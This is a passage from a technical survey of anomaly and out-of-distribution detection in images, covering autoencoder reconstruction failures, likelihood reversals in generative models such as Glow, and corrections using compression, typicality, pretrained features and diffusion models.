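The researchers also tested real images from MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, treating 4, 5 and 7 as normal. Their autoencoder had two convolutional layers in the encoder and two in the decoder, with ReLU throughout except for a sigmoid at the output. The code had only two entries, so they could cover its range with a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder, and measured the reconstruction error.

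An image near the code (−4.2, −5.2), away from the codes of the normal digits, had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as much. (These are presumably sums over the pixels, since the mean squared error cannot exceed 1 when pixels range from 0 to 1.) The image shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. A second autoencoder, trained on the digits 0 and 1, also rebuilt an anomaly well, this time from where the codes of the two digits meet. That image mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

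Not every such spot is a fault. At the edge of the 1s, the second autoencoder also rebuilt a steeply slanted 1 that was rare in the training data, and most users would want a detector to accept it. The faults also varied with the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some appeared or disappeared from one pass through the training data to the next. Someone who has only normal examples cannot easily tell whether a particular autoencoder has these faults.

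### Adding a distance between codes

In the diagonal example, the anomaly can be detected from its code but not from its residual, because its code is 1414 and normal codes lie between −1.41 and 1.41. Other anomalies can be detected from the residual but not from the code. The point (100, −100) has the code 0, in the middle of the normal codes, but its reconstruction is (0, 0) and its error is 10,000. An encoder has to give many different inputs the same code, and in PCA all inputs that differ only in the discarded directions share one. An anomaly can therefore have a normal code without resembling any normal input.

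This suggests using both. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, scored an image by

$$s(x) = \alpha\, M(g(x)) + \beta\, \ell(x, h(g(x))),$$

where $g$ is the encoder, $h$ the decoder, $M$ the Mahalanobis distance from the mean normal code, and $\ell$ the reconstruction loss. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the reciprocals of each term's standard deviation on held-out normal images, so neither term dominates. (Bouman and Heskes describe the distance as part of the training loss, but it enters only the score.)

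Each autoencoder was trained on one MNIST digit, and the other nine digits were treated as anomalies. At the code length where the residual alone worked best, adding the distance raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. The largest gain was for the digit 8, from 77.8% to 83.6%. The AUROC fell by 0.1 points for the digit 1 and from 92.0% to 80.2% for the digit 5, so the average over all ten digits rose by only about one point.

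The distance helped much more with longer codes, as the AUROC for autoencoders trained on the digit 2 shows:

| Entries in the code | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 798 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual alone | 87.2% | 90.0% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| Residual and code distance | 82.0% | 91.8% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 78.7% | 59.9% |

A longer code lets the autoencoder rebuild all inputs more accurately, including anomalies, so the residual becomes a worse anomaly score. The distance makes up for this at moderate code lengths, but not when the code is about as long as the image.

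Bouman and Heskes reply that distances and densities in code space do not always work either. Their mixture of the digits 0 and 1 has a code on the border between two normal groups, so it can have both a small distance and a small residual. The Mahalanobis distance is especially weak there if it uses a single mean. Denouden and colleagues avoided the problem by training on one digit at a time, and left the case of several normal classes for later work.

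### Does a short code prevent copying?

Several researchers attribute well-rebuilt anomalies to the identity shortcut, or peeking, in which the autoencoder learns to copy any input. If they are right, a code too short to hold a copy should solve the problem. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) argues that a sufficiently short code prevents the shortcut. Bouman and Heskes used a code of two numbers for 784 pixels partly to test this. Their code was too short to copy every input, yet the autoencoder still rebuilt some anomalies almost perfectly, so the shortcut cannot be the only cause.

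*Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) questions the need for a short code, using Bayesian autoencoders, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. The results of Denouden and colleagues give this view some support. With 798 entries in the code, enough to store the whole image, the residual still reached an AUROC of 99.8% for the digit 1 and 90.5% for 0. An autoencoder with room to copy its input does not always learn to do so, although the AUROC of 65.2% for the digit 2 shows that a long code can hurt detection.

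### How often real anomalies get through

The proof shows that perfectly rebuilt anomalies exist, but not that they are common in practice. PCA with two directions can perfectly rebuild only the points on a plane in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. If an anomaly deviates from the mean in a random direction, on average only 2/784 of its squared deviation, or 0.3%, lies in that plane, and the rest shows up in the error. But real anomalies share edges, strokes and smooth areas with normal images, so their deviations are not random, and an autoencoder that can rebuild these features in normal images can often rebuild them in anomalies too.

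Bouman and Heskes looked for failures among the decoder's own outputs, where they are easiest to find, and did not report how well their autoencoder detected real anomalies. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, reproduced the autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other digits, where its AUROC was 86.6%. Most real anomalies had larger reconstruction errors than most normal digits, so the contrived images are a poor guide to the autoencoder's average performance.

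Unfamiliar real images are harder to detect by reconstruction error. Even an autoencoder that Denouden and colleagues trained only on zeros rebuilt some images of other digits better than at least 48% of the test zeros. In *READ*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Images with richer content than CIFAR-10 had larger errors, consistent with the assumption. But images of similar complexity had about the same errors as normal ones, and simpler images, such as many photographs of house numbers, had smaller errors.

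Yamaç and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a plain autoencoder on clean, high-quality photographs and tested it on degraded ones. It detected added noise perfectly, but its AUROC was 56.8% for blur, 44.0% for rain and 29.5% for underwater images. Noise adds unpredictable detail that the autoencoder must rebuild, whereas blur and murky water remove detail. *Rethinking Reconstruction-based Graph-Level Anomaly Detection* also reports counterexamples in graphs, which are networks of linked nodes, and calls the effect "reconstruction flip".

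By contrast, *Two-Layer Convolutional Autoencoders Trained on Normal Data Provably Detect Unseen Anomalies* proves that training gradually aligns a small network's filters with the features of the normal data, so the network rebuilds those features better than the features of anomalies. The two results are probably compatible. An anomaly with features that the normal data lacks should get a large error, but (1000, 1000) has exactly the same feature as the normal points, only far more of it, and the mixture of 0 and 1 combines normal features in an abnormal way.

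Missing an anomaly because an autoencoder rebuilds it well is more acceptable in some uses than in others. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) scored 6,522 spectra of stars with ten separately trained autoencoders and flagged those with large errors in several of them, which makes the results less dependent on any single training run. A strange spectrum that all ten rebuild well would still be missed, but that is easier to accept for an astronomer looking for interesting stars than for an engineer monitoring a safety-critical machine.

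Bouman and Heskes are particularly worried about safety-critical uses. *Rethinking Anomaly Detection* (Bouman, 2025), the doctoral thesis that contains their study, concludes that there are "no guarantees" that autoencoders will rebuild anomalies poorly in practice. That conclusion is well supported, but there is less evidence for the thesis's claim that autoencoders can "often" rebuild anomalies almost perfectly. For tabular data, the thesis recommends starting with other methods. In a comparison of 33 algorithms on 52 real datasets, kNN did best on anomalies that are unusual only compared with their neighbours. The extended isolation forest, which measures how quickly random splits separate a point from the rest, did best on anomalies far from all the data.

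### Repairs

Bouman and Heskes advise users to search a trained autoencoder for anomalies that it rebuilds well, though they offer no fix of their own. If the code has only two entries, a grid search over the code is enough. For longer codes, they suggest an optimisation method that adjusts an artificial input step by step to lower its reconstruction error.

One fix is to limit what the decoder can receive. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019) adds a memory of typical normal codes, and the decoder works from a mixture of these instead of the input's own code. In its test on network-security data, the memory held 50 codes of three numbers each. In the diagonal example, a mixture of codes no larger than 1.41 would replace the code 1414, so the error for (1000, 1000) would be huge. A mixture of codes from two clusters might still rebuild an input that lies between them. Bouman and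 Heskes accept that a memory can limit extrapolation, but object that it complicates training and severely reduces the network's ability to rebuild anything, including normal data.

Another approach, used in *Targeted collapse regularized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2023), is to add a term to the training loss that packs the normal codes more tightly. This is different from shortening the codes, which can make detection worse. When Yamaç and colleagues lengthened the code for 4, 5 and 7 from two entries to nine, the AUROC rose from 86.6% to 89.3%. They argue that too short a code discards what distinguishes one normal group from another, so normal images also get large errors.

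Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explains why tight codes matter. A residual is a valid measure of unfamiliarity only if the input's code lies among the normal codes and the decoder turns every normal code back into a normal input. An anomaly with a normal code then comes out as something normal, which leaves a large residual. Without a normal code there is no such guarantee: an autoencoder without bias terms turns an all-black image, whose pixels are all zero, into an all-black image. Zhou therefore multiplies two probabilities,

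$$P(x \text{ is normal}) = P(g(x) \text{ is a normal code}) \cdot F\big(\mathrm{dist}(x, h(g(x)))\big),$$

where $F$ falls as the residual grows.

Very tight codes cannot hold all the detail of a photograph, so Zhou rebuilds a classifier's features instead of the pixels. At first, this lowered the AUROC from 89.2% to 36.7%, with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the normal data and cropped photographs from another collection as the anomalies. Unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, which tend to have smaller reconstruction errors. Dividing the error by the vector's length raised the AUROC to 98.6%, and the complete method reached 99.4%. However, the method needs class labels and a classifier that is very confident on normal images, and its results were less consistent with a second type of classifier.

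The normalised autoencoder, which Yoon, Noh and Park introduced in 2021, deals most directly with the gap in the training objective. Bouman and Heskes cite it as an example of constraining reconstruction outside the normal data. It turns the reconstruction error $E(x)$ into a probability density,

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx.$$

An autoencoder with zero error along an endless diagonal could not have such a density, because $\Omega$ would be infinite. Training lowers the average error on normal data and raises it on samples drawn from $p$. An algorithm draws these samples by moving points towards lower error while adding some noise, so in effect it searches for inputs that the autoencoder rebuilds too well.

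The search can take only a limited number of steps, so it samples $p$ imperfectly. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025), which runs one of the particle detectors at CERN, reports that training can become unstable and that the model may still rebuild anomalies. The collaboration instead trained its autoencoder to minimise the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the normal data. This distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to make one distribution match the other. In simulations, the new version detected many kinds of particle jets containing invisible dark matter that a standard autoencoder missed because it rebuilt them too well.

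A less demanding option is to train on altered copies of normal images. Bouman and Heskes object that earlier work of this kind did not measure how much of its improvement came from rebuilding fewer distant anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues come closer to identifying the cause. If normal points lie on either the horizontal or the vertical axis of a plane, a linear autoencoder that rebuilds both axes must rebuild the whole plane, including (1, 1), which lies on neither. They call this "join blindness". A nonlinear autoencoder could rebuild just the two axes, but ordinary training does not favor this result.

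Their remedy adds a perturbation to a normal input $x$ to get $\tilde{x}$, and trains the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of $\tilde{x}$ with the loss

$$d(\hat{x}, x) + \max\big(0,\ \alpha\, d(\tilde{x}, x) - d(\hat{x}, \tilde{x})\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\alpha$ sets a margin. The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, as in an autoencoder that removes noise. The second penalises an output that stays too close to the perturbed input. On 4, 5 and 7, this raised the AUROC only from 89.3% to 89.7%. Adding a second autoencoder that rebuilds the codes of the first, along with masking and a penalty that favours sparse codes, brought it to 92.9%.

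The errors for individual digits fit their explanation. The first autoencoder rebuilt 1 well, apparently from strokes it had learned for the normal digits, but the second had large errors on the codes of 1 and turned many of them into something like a 7. For 8, the image error was large and the code error small. The method's guarantee covers only the kinds of perturbation used in training, so it does not protect against anomalies in general. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal, the AUROC was only 71.7%, compared with 69.6% for the targeted-collapse autoencoder. The researchers had also used labelled anomalies to choose which version of each model to keep.

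## Street numbers that look likelier than the training photographs: generative likelihoods

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that some unfamiliar images had higher likelihoods under the deep generative models of the time than the models' own training images. Researchers had proposed using low density as a sign of novelty since the 1990s. Likelihood seems to avoid a problem with autoencoders, which can rebuild unfamiliar inputs well because nothing in their training objective discourages this. A density must integrate to one over all possible images, so a generative model that raises it for normal photographs has to lower it somewhere else.

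### The reversal

The researchers trained Glow, then a leading normalizing flow, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They tested it on SVHN, a collection of small photographs of house numbers. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension,

$$\mathrm{bpd}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x),$$

where $n = 3{,}072$ is the number of colour values in an image. Lower values mean higher likelihoods. The training photographs averaged 3.39 and new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46, but the house numbers averaged 2.39. A gap of about one bit for each of 3,072 values adds up to roughly 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical new photograph.

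Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, likewise gave 2.96 bits to new clothing and 1.83 to MNIST digits. Models trained on CelebA or ImageNet also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to their normal data. A Glow trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. The effect also appeared in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the gap was present throughout training.

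In later measurements, Glow's likelihood detected house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of only 5.5% to 8.3%. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC above 90%, but the same model detected random noise perfectly with the usual sign, so someone who has only normal data cannot tell which sign to use.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to the spread of the pixel values. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixels, but those of SVHN vary less. For a version of Glow whose determinant is the same for every image, they derived the approximation

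$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,\big(v_c^{\text{CIFAR}} - v_c^{\text{SVHN}}\big),$$

where $v_c$ is the total pixel variance in colour channel $c$, $\alpha_c$ depends on the trained weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the flow's Gaussian. The three differences in variance are 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5. Since $\alpha_c^2$ cannot be negative, house numbers come out likelier whatever weights the training finds. The approximation is crude, as it assumes equal means and holds only near them. It does fit another observation, that pulling an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

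### Simple images and predictable pixels

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared many more image sets and found that simpler images tended to have higher likelihoods. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters on black backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. To vary only the complexity, the team averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose steadily until each image was one flat colour.

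They then measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. On house numbers, Glow's likelihood did little more than measure how well an image compresses. Its AUROC as an anomaly score was 8.3%, and PNG file size alone had an AUROC of 7.7%.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain how this comes about inside a flow. Glow and a similar flow called RealNVP consist of coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the pixels into two sets, often like the black and white squares of a checkerboard. It copies set $A$ unchanged and transforms set $B$:

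$$y_B = \big(x_B + t(x_A)\big) \odot \exp\big(s(x_A)\big).$$

Here a neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from $x_A$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer's log-determinant adds the sum of the entries of $s$ to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies $x_B + t(x_A)$, and large outputs are improbable under the final Gaussian. The layer can combine a large scale with small outputs only if $-t(x_A)$ predicts $x_B$ accurately.

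An image gets a high likelihood if its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours. A pixel surrounded by black is probably black, whether the image shows a digit or a shoe. In the team's tests, coupling layers trained only on clothing predicted the missing pixels of digits well. Similarly, a smooth picture of a house number is easier to predict than a busy photograph of a frog, even for a network trained only on such photographs.

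The researchers also tried hiding half of the image at a time, so that most neighbours were missing. The first layer predicted the hidden half badly, but later layers did so almost perfectly, even for digits, because the first layer had stored information about one half in the other, where the next layer could use it. This resembles the copying that Bhattad and colleagues found in autoencoders, and the remedy is similar. Narrowing the networks that compute $s$ and $t$ limited the information they could pass on, and clothing became likelier than digits, but house numbers remained slightly likelier than CelebA faces.

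The flows were large enough to tell the image sets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of house numbers, it separated the two sets cleanly. But CelebA faces, which were not used in training, still had about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10 images.

They also prove that the usual training objective does not determine the likelihood a model assigns to unfamiliar images. For any bounded density and any finite list of unfamiliar images, there is another density that matches the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the listed images. The extra probability comes from the gaps between the training images. Both densities score equally well in training, so the model's architecture and the course of training determine which one it ends up near.

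### Dividing out the simplicity

If simple images have an unfair advantage, one can subtract it. With $L(x)$ for the compressed size in bits per dimension, Serrà and colleagues use the score

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A compressor amounts to a general-purpose model with probabilities $p_0(x) = 2^{-nL(x)}$, so $S$ is the logarithm of the ratio $p_0(x)/p(x)$, divided by $n$. A house number needs few bits under both models and no longer gains from being simple. The AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 were:

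| Test images | Likelihood alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1% | 100.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| CelebA faces | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 56.4% | 61.8% |

The team compared each test set with the training images, and even new CIFAR-10 photographs looked somewhat unfamiliar (last row), so the other rows call for some caution. About half of CIFAR-100's margin over chance may come from the model not having seen those particular images, rather than from their new categories. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the figures were 53.5% for CIFAR-100 and 51.4% for new CIFAR-10 photographs, so the correction barely helped on this near-OOD task.

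The choice of compressor also matters. For detecting digits among clothing images, the corrected Glow score reached 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. But JPEG2000 was the best of the three for detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs. It is hard to choose between them using normal data alone.

Other remedies replace the compressor with a second neural network. Ren and colleagues (2019) trained one on randomly altered copies of the normal images, so that it mostly modelled backgrounds, and divided the main model's likelihood by the second network's. Serrà and colleagues list an AUROC of 91.2% for this method on house numbers. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes another score, likelihood regret, which is how much a test image's likelihood improves after the model is fine-tuned on that image. It needs no second dataset but requires extra training for every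 input.

In the comparison by Serrà and colleagues, an ensemble that penalises disagreement between several generative models scored 100% at detecting house numbers but only 76.6% at detecting digits among clothing. The Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features scored 99.1% and 98.6% on the same two tasks, but that classifier was trained with the class labels of the normal data, which the generative models did not use.

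### High density without typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the mistake was to expect normal images to have the highest density. A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, with mean zero and variance one in each, has its highest density at the mean. But the squared distance of a random draw from the mean is a sum of 3,072 terms that average one each, so nearly all draws lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units away. The density at the mean is $e^{1536}$ times that of a typical draw, but draws almost never land near the mean because the region there has so little volume. The thin shell that contains nearly all the draws is called the typical set.

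House numbers may resemble the mean of this Gaussian, with a high density under a CIFAR-10 model but almost no chance of being sampled. As evidence, the researchers note that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling a house number. Similarly, an all-black image had the highest density of all the images tested on a Fashion-MNIST model, but that model never generates black images.

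Their test therefore flags inputs that are too likely as well as those that are not likely enough. For a batch of $M$ inputs it computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - h\right|,$$

where $h$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, an estimate of the model's entropy. The threshold for $\hat\epsilon$ comes from drawing many batches of held-out normal images and recording how far they stray from $h$.

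The test can miss an anomaly whose likelihood is ordinary. Serrà and colleagues tried the same idea on single images with Glow. It detected house numbers with an AUROC of 84.5%, but its AUROC for CelebA faces was 45.8%, compared with 62.1% for the plain likelihood. For the 2019 test itself, they list only 42.0% on house numbers in batches of two. The test works at a fixed threshold, so this may be the share of batches flagged rather than an AUROC. Larger batches make the average more precise, but Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs seldom arrive in batches that are either all normal or all anomalous.

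Li and colleagues add that whether a point is typical depends on what one measures. In the Gaussian above, the mean has a highly atypical length, zero instead of 55, but the average of its entries is also zero, which is the expected value for a random draw. The point (1, 1, …, 1) has the typical length, but the average of its entries is 55 standard deviations too high.

### An error too small to notice

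Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, conclude that the models are wrong to assign house numbers a high density among CIFAR-10 photographs. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the source of CIFAR-10, even with unlimited draws, so the true density there should be zero and a perfect model would detect every house number.

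One of their formal arguments is that if normal and unfamiliar images overlap, every detector must make some errors. This is true but matters little, because the error can be negligible. In the Gaussian example, a detector could flag everything within 10 units of the mean and practically never be wrong. Their argument about what CIFAR-10 could contain is more persuasive.

A model can be wrong in this way and still be excellent by the usual standards. Suppose a model gives CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers a density of zero. Now mix it with a model of house numbers, giving the second model a weight of one in a million:

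$$p'(x) = (1 - 10^{-6})\,p_{\text{CIFAR}}(x) + 10^{-6}\,p_{\text{SVHN}}(x).$$

The mixture would generate a house number once in a million images. The change lowers the log-likelihood of each photograph by less than two millionths of a bit, too little for any test of the model's fit to detect. House numbers are a million times less likely under the mixture than under a model trained on them alone. That is a loss of 20 bits per image, but only 0.006 bits for each of the image's 3,072 values. Glow trained on house numbers gives them 2.06 bits per dimension, so the mixture still gives them about 2.06, and they look far likelier than the photographs.

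This example also suggests that the typicality and misestimation accounts are compatible. The high density of house numbers is an error, and training doesn't correct it because the total probability involved is tiny. The architecture then determines which images get too high a density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that a likelihood test can fail without the model as a whole being badly calibrated.

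*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) offers another explanation. It measures an image's complexity by the number of directions in which similar images can vary, and it does not assume that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. *Resultant* (2024) still describes the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved.

### The same kind of flow on pretrained features

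If flows fail because they model neighbouring pixels, they should do better on inputs that describe what an image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with an EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which turned each image into 1,792 features. They trained a RealNVP flow on the features of one image set and used its likelihood to detect the other two. The AUROCs compare as follows:

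| Normal images | Unfamiliar images | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0% | 99.99% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 99.99% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.98% |

Both columns used a flow's likelihood as the score, so most of the improvement must come from the representation. There are fewer features than the 3,072 pixel values, but the researchers argue that a reduction of less than half cannot explain the difference. The flow also changed somewhat, using fully connected networks on features because a list of features has no neighbouring pixels to exploit. This change comes with the new representation, but it means that the inputs were not the only difference between the two experiments.

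The result for house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs is much weaker than the others. CIFAR-10 contains ten different kinds of object, so its features probably cover a wide region, and the features of many house numbers may fall inside it. CelebA contains only faces, and the same house numbers were almost perfectly distinguishable from them. The team did not try a Mahalanobis or kNN distance on the same features, so the experiment does not show whether the flow was needed.

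Two other findings fit the explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on tables of particle-physics measurements, where each column already has a meaning. The AUROCs were between 70.7% and 87.6%, with no reversal. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that the classifier tended to make mistakes where the features had low probability.

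### What the density leaves out

Even a perfect density is only half of what a detector needs, according to Li and colleagues. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is out-of-distribution are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})},$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. A generative model of the normal data estimates only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, which the researchers write as $p(x)$. Ranking inputs by low $p(x)$ is correct if anomalies are spread evenly over the space, so that $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ is constant. But "evenly" depends on the coordinates, as in the earlier example of recording $x^2$ instead of $x$. The ratio of the two densities doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Seen this way, the compression score of Serrà and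 colleagues is a guess about the missing term, with anomalies assumed to be likelier the better they compress.

Li and colleagues illustrate the point in one dimension. Normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, anomalies follow one with mean 2, and the model is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean $\mu$. All three have variance 1. The model fits the normal data best at $\mu = 0$, where it flags inputs far from zero on either side and has an AUROC of 85.5%. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the fit gets worse without limit, but the AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best possible, because the score then ranks inputs further to the right as more anomalous.

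The example shows that a better density can make a worse detector, but it isn't a reason to use a bad density. The improvement comes entirely from choosing $\mu$ with knowledge of which side the anomalies lie on. If they were centred on −2 instead, the correct model would still reach 85.5%, while the model with $\mu$ near minus infinity would drop to 7.9%.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that for practically any score, there are anomalies it cannot distinguish from normal data. For example, if normal data come from a round Gaussian in the plane, their density depends only on the distance from the centre. Anomalies drawn only from the right half of that Gaussian have the same distribution of densities as normal points, so using density as the score gives an AUROC of 50%. Comparing detectors therefore makes sense only for a stated family of anomalies.

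In their first experiment on real images, Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix. Its density corresponds to the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. They then blended the covariance matrix step by step with the identity matrix, which turns the distance into Euclidean distance. As they did so, the model fit normal images steadily worse but got better at detecting images from new categories. A better-fitting density is therefore not necessarily a better detector, even with pretrained features. The Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions in which normal features vary least, and the new categories presumably differed in other directions.

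The researchers also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on the pixels of CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. Detection was poor for the flows with the worst fit, improved as the fit improved, and then declined as the fit improved further. The likelihood of normal images is therefore not a reliable guide for choosing a model.

They suggest modelling only a coarse description of each image. Suppose the normal data contain a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with equal numbers of dogs and cats. A model that captures the frequency of every breed will rate each dog as a hundred times less likely than each cat, although both are equally normal to someone looking for other animals. A description that recorded only "dog" or "cat" would avoid this, but choosing it requires some idea of which differences matter.

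### Diffusion models

The third experiment used a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. During training, it learns to remove random noise added to images at many different strengths. Its average error, the diffusion loss, is closely related to a bound on the likelihood. Li and colleagues used the diffusion loss from a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet as an anomaly score. The score worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but it failed badly on close-up photographs of textures, many of which the model could accurately restore from noisy versions without having trained on them.

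The loss is sensitive to image complexity, a weakness it shares with older models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that the effect is strong, particularly at low noise levels, and proposed a ratio that corrects for it.

Other detectors use diffusion models without relying on a likelihood. Graham and colleagues (2023) add noise to the test image, use the model to remove the noise, and compare the result with the original. Liu and colleagues (2023) remove part of the image and use the model to fill it in, much as Bhattad and colleagues (2018) did with an autoencoder.

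Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the approach with a method called DISC. It adds noise at many levels and compares each noisy image with the model's cleaned-up version in several ways, including pixel error, local structure, texture, and distance in the features of another network. The results form one long vector per image. An isolation forest fitted to the vectors of normal images then provides the anomaly score. The team also trained a small classifier on labelled examples to name the kind of anomaly, such as a new category or blacked-out pixels. The Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features served as one of the baselines:

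| | AUROC, CIFAR-10 normal | AUROC, ImageNet normal | Naming the kind, CIFAR-10 | Naming the kind, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 19.0% |
| All baseline scores together | – | – | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 82.6% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the feature distance beat DISC by little more than the variation between training runs, and was well ahead of the method of Graham and colleagues, at 75.3%. On ImageNet, DISC led by ten points. These averages depend heavily on what counts as an anomaly. The CIFAR-10 tests included mirror images of normal photographs, which many users would want a detector to accept, and the ImageNet tests included corrupted pictures of familiar categories. A classifier learns to ignore such changes, so these tests put its features at a disadvantage.

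DISC's clearest advantage is in identifying the kind of anomaly on ImageNet, where a single distance did no better than guessing. Jaziri and colleagues extend the proof by Zhang and colleagues to show that two quite different kinds of anomaly can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so one number is not enough to tell them apart. DISC needs more computation, since the diffusion model has to process every test image at many noise levels. One of its comparisons uses learned features, so it is not a purely generative alternative to them. DISC also includes texture and frequency measurements, partly to catch changes that those features miss.

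## One object category as normal: nearest neighbours in ImageNet features

Kirichenko and colleagues treated all ten categories of CIFAR-10 as normal and tried to detect images from other datasets. A more common test of anomaly detectors uses a single dataset. With CIFAR-10, the experimenter picks one category, such as cats, and gives the detector the 5,000 training photographs from that category. The detector then scores 10,000 new photographs, of which 1,000 show cats and the rest show the other nine categories, such as dogs and trucks. Each category takes a turn as the normal one, and the usual summary is the average of the ten AUROCs.

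All the photographs come from the same source, so a detector cannot succeed merely by recognising which collection a photograph came from, as it partly could with the odd faces in Bhattad and colleagues' work. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in OOD detection to the same problem.

Early comparisons on such tasks were hard to interpret. Burlina, Joshi and Wang (2019), in *Where's Wally Now?*, complained that most researchers used small images or few classes, that different groups chose problems of different difficulty, and that many of the reported differences were not statistically significant. Their framework covers both discriminative embeddings, such as a classifier's features, and generative ones, from models that learn to produce images. They built shared test sets from CIFAR-10 and from 125 ImageNet categories, and proposed plotting a detector's AUROC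 against a formal measure of the problem's complexity. Their own generative detector outperformed the best recent generative detectors.

### The nearest-neighbour baseline

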